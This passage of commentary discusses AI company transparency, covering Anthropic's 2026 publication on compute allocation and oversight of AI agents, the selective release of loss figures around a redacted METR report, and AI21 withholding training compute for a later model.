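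Anthropic has changed its view of what it can publish. In 2025 it earned no points for compute in the transparency index, which included a question about how a company divides its computing power between teams. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* included a snapshot of how the company allocates compute, and measures of how much AI contributes to its research and how well staff oversee AI agents. The company said the public needed more information as the world considered slowing AI development. Anthropic still needed to compete, so at least some of its earlier secrecy was probably a choice.

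When a company publishes voluntarily, it still chooses which facts to disclose. Kaplan published the loss curve on the same day that White refused to give Byrne's committee the evidence missing from METR's report. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, had suspected that the unredacted report contained Anthropic's loss figures, but he said he had no private information. If he was right, Anthropic released in December information it had removed as too sensitive a month earlier. A company can also stop disclosing a type of information, as AI21 did when it disclosed the training compute for one model and withheld it for the next.
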